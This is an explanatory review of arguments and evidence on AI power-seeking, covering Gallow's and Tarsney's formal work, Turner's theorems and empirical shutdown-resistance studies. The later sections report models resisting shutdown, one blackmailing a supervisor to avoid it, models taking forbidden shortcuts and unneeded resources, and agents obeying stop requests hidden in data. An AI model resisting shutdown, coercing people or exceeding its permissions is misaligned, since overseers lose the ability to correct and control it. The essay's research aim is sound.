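Gallow tests the idea that power helps with almost any goal by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. He randomly draws a function that scores each way the world could turn out by how well it would satisfy her. He then specifies a decision with n options and asks whether Sia has a greater than 1/n chance of choosing a particular one. This test is lenient, since an option with a 30% chance of being chosen from four would pass.

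Suppose Sia faces a single choice between an act that leads to a world where she survives and one that leads to a world where she doesn't. If her desires are random, they are as likely to favour one world as the other, so she has no general tendency to choose survival. Gallow likewise finds no general bias towards enhancing her cognition, developing new technology or acquiring resources.

He does find three other tendencies. Sia will tend to preserve her desires, as Bostrom thought, and to leave less to chance. If she can have world A, world B or a coin toss between them, the toss can never be better than whichever world she prefers.

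Her remaining tendency is to take acts that give her more choices later. Suppose one act leads to a single world, and another lets her choose later among three different worlds. If each of the four worlds is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a 75% chance of taking the second act.

Keeping options open can look the same as trying to survive. If shutting down is the act that leads to a single world, Sia will avoid it three times out of four. Gallow accepts that keeping options open may coincide with surviving or gaining power in particular decisions, but he denies that they are the same. According to Thorstad, one of Gallow's reasons is that disempowering people could close off options by leaving Sia with fewer agents to interact with. Keeping options open can also conflict with Sia's tendency to leave less to chance, because an act that opens up many later plans may leave more to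 chance. When a critic argued that most such agents would gather power early and use it later, Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what they would do.

The weakest part of the test is probably its use of random desires. An agent with random desires could find a world with 1,000 paperclips wonderful, one with 1,001 dreadful and one with 1,002 wonderful again. Under real goals, similar worlds usually have similar value. An agent that wants more of something it has to make will find energy and materials useful in most situations, and Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples are mostly agents of this kind. Gallow's results therefore count against a literal reading of "almost any goal" but show much less about the goals that companies might train into AI systems.

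Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, because Bostrom's argument seemed to suggest this. He concludes that the tendencies he found support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

### Why most people don't rob banks

Thorstad argues that an AI could find power very useful and still refuse to disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally bend these scruples, but he would not abandon them, even for a great deal of money. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

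Scruples restrain only agents that have them. Omohundro's chess robot cares only about chess, so it would refrain from robbing a bank only because it might fail or get caught, not because it valued the law. Bostrom warns that a system calculating the decimals of pi might cooperate with people while this helped its calculations, then destroy them once it expected that doing so would let it calculate more decimals.

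Thorstad can accept all this. But he argues that someone still has to show that AI systems will have very weak scruples or none, which doesn't follow from the usefulness of power. He seems right about the structure of the argument, since instrumental convergence can explain why a badly misaligned system would be dangerous, but not why a system would be badly misaligned.

Whether weak scruples are enough to restrain an AI depends on its other goals. Suppose an AI running a company values each completed order at 1 and counts breaking the law as a loss of 1,000. It will not steal to complete 500 more orders, but it will steal to complete 10,000. A larger penalty only raises the number of orders needed to make stealing worthwhile. If the total value of extra orders levels off at 900, no number of them will be enough. A rule that the system never breaks, whatever the gain, would also work, as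 long as it covered the situation.

The comparison with people is therefore less reassuring for a very powerful system with an open-ended goal. Most people turn down small temptations, but very few have had a safe opportunity to take over the world, so their restraint is weak evidence about what such a system would do with one.

### Does an AI have to be a maximiser?

Many of these arguments picture an AI as an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent gives each possible outcome W a utility U(W) and chooses the act a with the highest value of

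EU(a) = Σ P(W | a) × U(W)

where the sum is over all the outcomes and P(W | a) is the probability of each one if the agent does a.

Omohundro expected AI to become like this because other patterns of choice can be wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste time and energy driving in circles forever. A rival could exploit such preferences for money. He expected a self-improving system to remove these weaknesses before anyone found them, and eventually to behave like the rational agent of economic theory.

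Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or refuses to bet, may lose little by having some incoherent beliefs. Bales and colleagues report that Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have both challenged the argument from exploitation, partly because avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility are less closely connected than simple versions of the argument require. A coherent maximiser also needn't have a single-minded goal, since U could give great weight to honesty or to leaving people alone.

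*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises another objection, that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search. That set doesn't include the power switch, so more computing power would not lead the program to defend the switch. This is right about ordinary chess programs but much less convincing for an agent that can use the internet and write its own plans, because those plans can include the computer it runs on and the people in charge of it.

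K. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people could, and should, build advanced AI without goals of this kind. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, advanced AI need not be an agent or seek power by default, although *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* notes that there may be pressures toward agency. One pressure Carlsmith describes is that systems that pursue goals are useful for complicated work, so developers may build them on purpose, or training for that work may produce them by accident. Auto-GPT, which gave ChatGPT internet access and some ability to act, was an early attempt to build such a system on purpose. Drexler's alternative may be possible, but companies have since kept building agents that can work alone for hours.

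The three claims depend to different degrees on the assumption that the system is a maximiser. Money and computing power can be useful to a system that isn't one. To pursue them, a system would have to plan ahead and care about the results, but its preferences could be quite untidy. The claim about catastrophe depends on the assumption most, because an agent that stops when the result is good enough will usually have no use for the whole world's resources. Such an agent could still be dangerous if people stood in the way of even a good-enough result and it gave their welfare little weight.

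## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom supported their claim about "almost any goal" with examples, so a critic can reply that they picked goals that fit the claim. Several researchers have since tried to prove a version of it. They describe an environment mathematically, consider all the goals an agent could have in it, and work out for how many of those goals the agent does better by staying switched on or keeping its options open. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), and most later theorems build on it.

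### States, actions and rewards

The theorem uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, such as positions in a maze. Its action in each state determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number as its reward for every time step it spends there.

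A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its full value. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. An agent with γ close to 1 cares mostly about where it ends up, while an agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state.

A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total reward. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function, treating each reward function as a goal the agent might have. They then ask which actions are optimal for most of these goals.

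### Power as average achievable value

A rich person has more power than a prisoner because the rich person could achieve more, whatever they happened to want. Turner and colleagues turn this idea into a formula:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

In this formula, s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could earn starting from s with that reward function, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and its choices can't change that reward. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, which stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

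Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random number. If the agent can instead move between two states or stay in either one, it will go to the better state and stay there, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n such states, the power is n/(n + 1).

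Turner and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that states with more options have more power. If everything the agent can do from one state has a counterpart in what it can do from another, the other state has at least as much power for most reward functions. The second is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose the agent can go left or right, the region on the right contains a copy of the region on the left, and the agent can't reach either region any other way. Going right will then be optimal at least as often as going left.

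An optimal agent doesn't always seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. When rewards are random, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

### What "most" means

Because there are infinitely many reward functions, Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting the ways to rearrange a single function's rewards among states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action as favour the alternative.

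For example, suppose a patient agent can either enter a shutdown state or go into a room with two states, A and B, and stay in whichever gives more reward. If the rewards for the three states are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them.

| Shutdown | State A | State B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | room |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | room |
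| 5 | 0 | 10 | room |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | room |

The agent prefers shutdown in two of the six. Any three different numbers would give the same split, so if we draw the rewards independently from one distribution, shutdown is best in one case in three. An agent with no patience (γ = 0) would compare shutdown only with the first state it enters in the room, so it would prefer shutdown half the time.

In a larger environment, the split can be far more lopsided. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to run into a ghost can end up in only one state by dying, but in thousands by staying alive. Turner and colleagues show that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid dying straight away, even though most of their reward functions are nothing like the game's usual score.

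The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks do not meet these conditions, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some arrangements of reward are more likely than others. They say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

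### Agents that are not optimal

The agent does not have to be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a much weaker condition they call retargetability. Suppose that whenever an agent chooses shutdown, n changes to its settings would each make it choose something else, and that no two of these changes produce the same settings. Then at least n times as many settings lead the agent to avoid shutdown as to choose it. In the table above, the settings are the rewards. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for A or B turns each of the two shutdown rows into two room rows, which gives a ratio of four to two.

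The settings don't have to resemble goals. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a Pac-Man player whose only setting is a number from 1 to 6. It dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise, so five of the six settings keep it alive even though it has no goals. A player that dies whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult adventure game. DQN, an older learning method, never got out of the first room, so no change to the rewards could send it elsewhere. A method that explores the whole level can learn to go almost anywhere, depending on its rewards. They infer that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real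 world. This inference relies on the assumption, which they call speculation, that highly capable agents will have internal goals and that different rewards will produce different goals.

By this time Turner had become more cautious about equating rewards with goals. In a footnote, he and Tadepalli admit that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely when they suggest that it describes a trained agent's goals. They cite an essay Turner wrote that year, in which he argues that reward changes a network during training but does not necessarily become the network's goal. They also accept that their results would not be worrying if the AI were aligned. For example, people would want a map-making robot to protect itself.

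### Avoiding shutdown is not taking over

Thorstad thinks the theorems support the wrong conclusion. They concern whether an agent will let people switch it off, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent could resist shutdown without seeking nearly that much power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it, and they say they don't yet formally understand when their kind of power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

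Power in the theorems' sense can be innocent. The same theorem suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase, because smashing it would leave the robot fewer options. Thorstad points out that an agent could also seek power in this sense to save the whales or help humanity.

One could reply that resistance to shutdown matters even if it is only part of the argument. If a system has a harmful goal for some other reason, people will hope to switch it off, and the theorems suggest this may be difficult. Thorstad accepts that the claim about shutdown matters in this way, although the claim doesn't explain where the harmful goal would come from.

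The model also contains only one agent, so we can't use it to work out how much power others would lose as that agent gained it. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza, all so meek that they will accept any toppings someone suggests. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. An AI that refuses to be switched off is in such a contest with the people who want to switch it off. The theorems don't establish whether it could win just by copying itself to another computer or would have to disable everyone who could interfere.

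### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that designers could easily change the result by changing the environment. He imagines Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Everything that happens there is harmless, such as counting sheep.

Suppose we add a Dreamland with seven states to the earlier example. The agent can now stay in any of ten states, including shutdown. If we draw their rewards independently from one distribution, the state with the highest reward will be in Dreamland seven times out of ten. (In Thorstad's own version, Dreamland replaces shutdown, so the figure would be seven in nine.) Dreamland also has a power of 7/8, compared with 2/3 for the room, even though an agent in Dreamland can't affect anything outside it.

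Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that ways of counting sheep are much the same, they have to give up the assumption behind the original result, because the number of states no longer shows how attractive an option is.

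The second response is surely more realistic, but it makes the numbers depend heavily on how we divide the same situation into states. With ten separate states, the agent chooses something harmless, either shutdown or Dreamland, in eight cases out of ten. If we count shutdown and Dreamland as a single state, this falls to one in three. If the two states in the room are also similar enough to count as one, it rises to one in two.

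Perhaps the best reply is to count only differences that a realistic goal would depend on. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this for Montezuma's Revenge, using rewards that depend on which items the player has collected, such as keys and swords, and then swapping the items' values. If an agent stays in the first room because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two values sends it out to find a sword. Adding thousands of new screens with the same items would not change this count.

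But somebody still has to decide which features matter. Most goals people would give an AI probably concern the outside world, and the AI could probably do little to achieve them while shut down or counting sheep. That is a good reason to expect such an AI to avoid both, but it comes from what we know about the goals, not from counting states.

### What most goals tell us about one agent

Thorstad doubts that facts about most goals would tell us much about a particular system's goal, even if we could agree on how to count goals. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would produce someone who prefers robbery. If we add blackmail and murder as options, helping her is best in only six of the 24 ways to assign the four values. But this doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing and reasoning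 didn't assign his values at random.

He thinks the same applies to a superintelligence. Even if its training and its ability to learn about morality were imperfect, it could reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, no matter how many terrible options it had.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a preliminary reply. They count only goals compatible with training, meaning reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the coin game described earlier, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both compatible goals.

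The agent then faces a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it visited in training. Rewards in the new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so we can swap them among those states in any way and the resulting goal will still be compatible with training. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some of the other new states repeatedly. If there are n states it can revisit, and it is patient enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single one, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals will lead it to avoid shutdown. That is two-thirds with two such states and 90% with nine.

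This shows that good behaviour in training may not determine how an agent will later respond to shutdown. It also partly answers Thorstad's complaint that the original model ignores training. But Krakovna and Kramar have to assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with the training. They call these simplifying assumptions and hope later work will relax them.

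The assumption of a random pick is the hardest to accept, for the reason Belrose and Pope gave against other counting arguments. The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters, because it means that staying switched on can never make things worse. An agent that expected only negative rewards would have a reason to shut down.

The result also depends on shutdown being new to the agent. If training had included orders to shut down, it would have partly fixed the reward for shutdown, and we could no longer swap that reward freely. Developers can therefore weaken the argument by training systems to accept shutdown in a wide range of situations. A very capable system might still face a choice unlike any in its training, such as its first real opportunity to prevent anyone from ever switching it off.

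### Tarsney's version

Tarsney wanted a result that assumes less about the environment and what goals look like. He uses decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. The agent receives no rewards before the end. It assigns a utility to each final outcome and maximises its expected utility.

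Each position in the tree gives the agent a choice of lotteries, which are assignments of probabilities to the outcomes. Tarsney says an agent has more power when it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he assigns random utilities to the outcomes. He doesn't specify their distribution, but he assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, that no set of goals is ruled out, and that the agent almost never finds all outcomes equally good.

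He then proves how such an agent would choose between two positions, X and Y, for four definitions of "wider".

| X gives more power than Y if | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and some others | more likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose X |
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and some others, once we relabel the outcomes | at least as likely to choose X |
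| X extends Y's range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | more likely to choose X |

Money can provide the kind of power in the second row. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, each with a one-in-three chance if the agent does nothing. With a little money, the agent can raise the chance of any one outcome to 40%, and with more money it can raise it to 60%. Unless it finds all three outcomes equally good, it will want more money, whatever its goal. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the money.

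Tarsney thinks survival usually gives an agent power of the kind in the first row. An agent that stays switched on can do nothing, which leads to roughly what would happen without it, and it also has other options. Free information works similarly because the agent can ignore it. These results give a precise sense in which power is a convergent instrumental goal.

They also avoid some of the trouble with Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can't bring about anything outside it, so Dreamland doesn't offer all the lotteries available in the room. The first two definitions therefore don't rank it above the room. The third still does, because relabelling makes seven ways of counting sheep a wider choice than two actions in the real world.

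Tarsney says that the claim about survival is also an idealisation. Suppose an agent cares about whether it has obeyed its owner, and its owner orders it to shut down. If it refuses, it can still do nothing or switch itself off later, but it will not have obeyed the order when it was given. Resisting shutdown therefore rules out an outcome that this agent might value more than any other.

### Choices that power does not rank

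Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so all four definitions may fail to rank the options. Tarsney proves that this problem is unavoidable. Unless we know more about how a random agent's goals arose, no ranking of every possible position by power can predict even which of two positions the agent is at least as likely to choose.

His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves each of the other nine with a chance of about 11%. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, which leaves each of the others with a chance of about 8%.

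An agent that would be happy with nine of the outcomes but hates the tenth will prefer the position that rules out the tenth, because this gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of about 92%. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome will prefer the position that makes that outcome more likely, because this gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Neither position gives both agents more power, so to predict which one an AI would choose, we would need to know how many of the outcomes it would be happy with.

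### Near-absolute power

The difficulty mostly disappears if one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get whatever it likes best, so no other position can be better for it. Certainty is probably impossible, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive.

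An agent would still seek near-absolute power only if its chance of success were high enough compared with what it expects otherwise. Suppose it gives a utility of 1 to the outcome it likes best and 0 to a failed takeover. If it expects a utility of 0.3 from leaving things as they are, it will try to take over when its chance of success is above about 30%. If it expects 0.95, it will need a chance above about 95%. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a world like today's. Even the most powerful people now have nothing close to absolute power, and seeking more can mean taking great risks and giving up a quiet private life.

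An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. If we know nothing about its goals, Tarsney suggests, we have no reason to think this dislike is more likely than a liking for power, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. But developers could try to train this dislike into a system. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, and he accepts that they may have values that make them reluctant to seek power. He also notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

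## Tests for self-preservation and power-seeking in current models

The theorems describe agents with random goals, so they can't show what a particular language model will do when someone tries to switch it off. Researchers have tried to find out by staging such situations. Most tests concern shutdown, which is easy to stage and score. A few check whether models take money, computing time or access rights that nobody gave them.

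### What a test would have to show

A model might refuse to shut down for reasons that have little to do with instrumental convergence. Its instructions might conflict, or someone might have asked it to play a robot that fears death. It might treat the request as a test and respond based on a guess about what the testers want. Or it might treat the request as coming from an intruder, in which case its owner would probably want it to refuse.

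A convincing test would therefore have to show that a model resisted without encouragement, despite instructions it had no good reason to misread, and that it did so because resisting was useful for some goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that even this would be evidence about a single task, while instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals.

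To find out whether a model breaks a rule because doing so is useful, researchers can change how useful it is and keep the rest of the situation the same. If the model breaks the rule just as often when doing so achieves nothing, usefulness doesn't explain the behavior.

It also matters why a model resists shutdown. A model told to solve ten problems can't finish if someone switches it off after the third. If it resists only for that reason, its user may be able to fix the problem by telling it that allowing shutdown takes priority over finishing. This would be much less likely to work on a model that had acquired a lasting goal of survival in training. Resistance without such a goal is milder but still a worry, because a model could work out in each new task that staying on would help.

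### Written scenarios and simulated workplaces

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests language models on 76 written scenarios in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of themselves, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as instrumental behaviour.

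*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reproduces some of the scenarios. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt includes a reminder that success is the model's ultimate goal and a request for its plans, including any steps that people "may not immediately notice". In another, the model has to report on a delayed project to a boss who cares only about results and may replace the model.

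These prompts more or less invite a deceptive plan, and the model only has to write about the plan, not carry it out. A high score therefore shows that a model can produce this kind of reasoning, but falls far short of showing that it would act on it unprompted.

Anthropic tested models in simulated workplaces, where they had more to do. In the best-known case, from 2025, Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had told it to do this, so the result is better evidence of self-preservation than a written plan.

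But the researchers had adjusted the scenario to bring out bad behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why this makes the causes hard to identify. Suppose researchers start with a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and the model behaves well. They adjust the details until it misbehaves. When they then remove the threat of replacement, it misbehaves less often. This doesn't show that the model was protecting itself, because the researchers had picked a version that happened to produce misbehaviour, and almost any change to it would probably have reduced the rate.

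Jarviniemi's team had the same difficulty. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they tested each adjustment on randomly chosen versions of a scenario and randomly chosen models, instead of tuning one version until it worked.

Imitation could also explain some apparent self-preservation. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be repeating patterns from human writing, in which people protect each other, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Instrumental reasoning seems a poor explanation, because saving another model doesn't obviously help with most tasks.

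### The dispute over Palisade's shutdown test

In 2025, Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026).

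The researchers had told these models to finish the problems but had given them no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with the task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

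Researchers at Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions further by explaining how to comply. Three leading models now accepted shutdown every time, even when the researchers said a newer model would replace them.

These results fit models that are trying to finish a job under conflicting orders much better than models with a strong drive to survive, which should have appeared when the models faced replacement. But ambiguity explains Grok 4's behavior less well, because it kept resisting after an instruction that most people would find clear enough. The explanation also does little to reassure someone running an agent at work, who won't always think to rank every instruction in advance.

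### Asking newer models to stop

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, a much broader test of newer models. At various points in records of agents working on software tasks, they inserted a request to stop and asked a model to continue from there. Some records came from standard benchmarks and others from real developers' conversations. The reasons given for stopping included an emergency elsewhere and a cancelled task. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator.

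In 63,000 tests, seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in the developers' conversations. Removing the signature check made a large difference. Biyani and colleagues also hid stop requests in files and other data that the agents read while working. The agents were supposed to ignore these requests.

| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a real request, without check | Obeyed a hidden request |
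|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The figures in the table, all for Terminal-Bench 2, suggest that a low rate of resistance isn't always a good sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when its operator asked, but it usually stopped for anyone else too. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the real requests when it couldn't check them, and none when it could. A test without a signature check would have made Fable 5 look far more resistant to its operator than it was.

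Suspicion doesn't explain all the failures, however. In the developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was real. The models often gave mundane reasons, such as that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When a request told Kimi K3 to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text to read and write), it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The models gave no explanation for many of their failures on the benchmarks, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

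The signature also helps make sense of an earlier result. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) sent models security alerts telling them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%, although the alerts contained the correct code. Claude argued that someone could have stolen the code, and GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message. No signed message was available, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these models would have accepted one.

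### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Power might be useful in situations other than shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a budget shortfall threatens a cloud service. The agent can reduce the service's costs and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

Together, ten models used the shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The researchers ran every task in several versions, which makes it possible to see what affected the rate.

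| Version of the task | Runs in which the model used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden shortcut, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but with vague rules | 6.7% |
| Same, but the task is critical | 1.9% |
| Same, but the official route is blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted shortcut that helps | 8.1% |
| Permitted shortcut that doesn't help | 0.5% |

The last two rows come closest to showing an instrumental reason, because only the shortcut's usefulness changed and models almost stopped using it. The shortcut was permitted, so using it was not defiance. Models did break rules to finish the task when the official route was blocked. In most of the cases the researchers reviewed, the model had tried the official route first. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

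In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a policy reminder also reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 when the official route was blocked. In Palisade's test, too, a few words changed the behaviour considerably.

Azarm and colleagues looked for less specific forms of power-seeking. They put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system for a total of 2,800 tasks. A language model flagged 51 of these for actions such as acquiring unnecessary resources, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags. The corrected estimates of how often each model took such actions ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it invented instructions for tasks it had not yet received and started work on them.

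In some runs, the researchers warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. On its own, this warning did not increase flagged power-seeking, which was 1% with the threat and 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat with a fairly harmless sort of self-preservation, openly returning to earlier tasks and trying to fix its failures.

The low rates might mean that the test missed something. To check, the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek extra privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge can therefore recognise blatant power-seeking, but it might still miss a subtle attempt. Human reviewers also checked only some of the runs that the judge labelled harmless, and assumed that the rest were labelled correctly.

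### Does training or greater capability make it worse?

Some early results suggested that self-preservation increases with capability. Palisade's most capable models resisted shutdown most often. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises a study by Perez and colleagues (2023), which found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. However, the study measured these preferences through answers to questionnaires.

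Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of self-preservation and power-seeking, because it rewards models for achieving results. Alparslan and colleagues tested this with OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. After learning from example answers, the 7-billion-parameter version gave instrumental answers to 25.0% of the InstrumentalEval scenarios. Training on preferred answers raised this to 38.2%. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as maths and coding, then raised it to a peak of 46.1% after 200 steps. The rate later fell to 11.8% in the finished model.

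A version with 32 billion parameters scored 35.5% before these later stages and 22.4% at the end, higher than the smaller model at both points. The researchers did not test it at the stages in between, so it is unknown whether it had a similar peak.

The final drop in the smaller model is ten scenarios out of 76, and it depends heavily on one judge, GPT-4o. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of answers at the start, 55% at the peak and 88% at the end. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed about as often (75%, 54% and 88%), so the second judge adds almost no support for the rise and fall.

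Even if the pattern is real, it may not apply to the training that matters most for the argument. Training on maths problems offers little reward for acquiring resources or staying switched on, but training agents to run a business for months might offer a great deal. The OLMo-3 results count against the claim that reinforcement learning always increases such behaviour, but they don't show what longer and more open-ended training would do.

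Järviniemi and colleagues looked for a trend across models instead. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios, and varied 12 features of each scenario independently. Six features should matter to a strategic agent, such as whether it faces replacement, whether people will review its actions, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

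The two groups of features explained misbehaviour about equally well. Strategic features did not become more or less important as models became more capable. Some evidence suggested that more capable models reacted more strongly when their goals conflicted with those of people, although the models varied a lot. This last result matters because such conflicts are what people who worry about misalignment have in mind.

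In *ShutdownMod*, resistance didn't simply increase with capability either. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 almost always complied when they could verify a request, while Qwen 3.8, with only 27 billion parameters, resisted most. These models differ in both training and ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. A more capable model might also be better at noticing a test and behaving well during it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that models suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

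### From resisting shutdown to catastrophe

People who doubt that AI could cause an existential catastrophe often say we could just switch it off. The usual reply is that it may be hard to design a competent agent that will let us do so when its actions are leading to catastrophe. Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. But he thinks the reply needs more evidence, and gives four reasons why Palisade's results are not enough to support it.

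Nothing the models did would cause serious harm. The evidence came from one study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained when models were told to comply came from Grok 4. The DeepMind researchers eliminated resistance in the models they tested by making the instructions clearer.

The complaint about relying on a single study is somewhat weaker now that *ShutdownMod* has found resistance in several models and many tasks. But the rates of resistance were mostly low, which supports Thorstad's argument more than it weakens it. His point about clear instructions also looks stronger, because it mattered so much whether the models could verify a request. If these models had a strong and stable drive to survive, their resistance should not vary so much with the wording of a request or a way to check who sent it.

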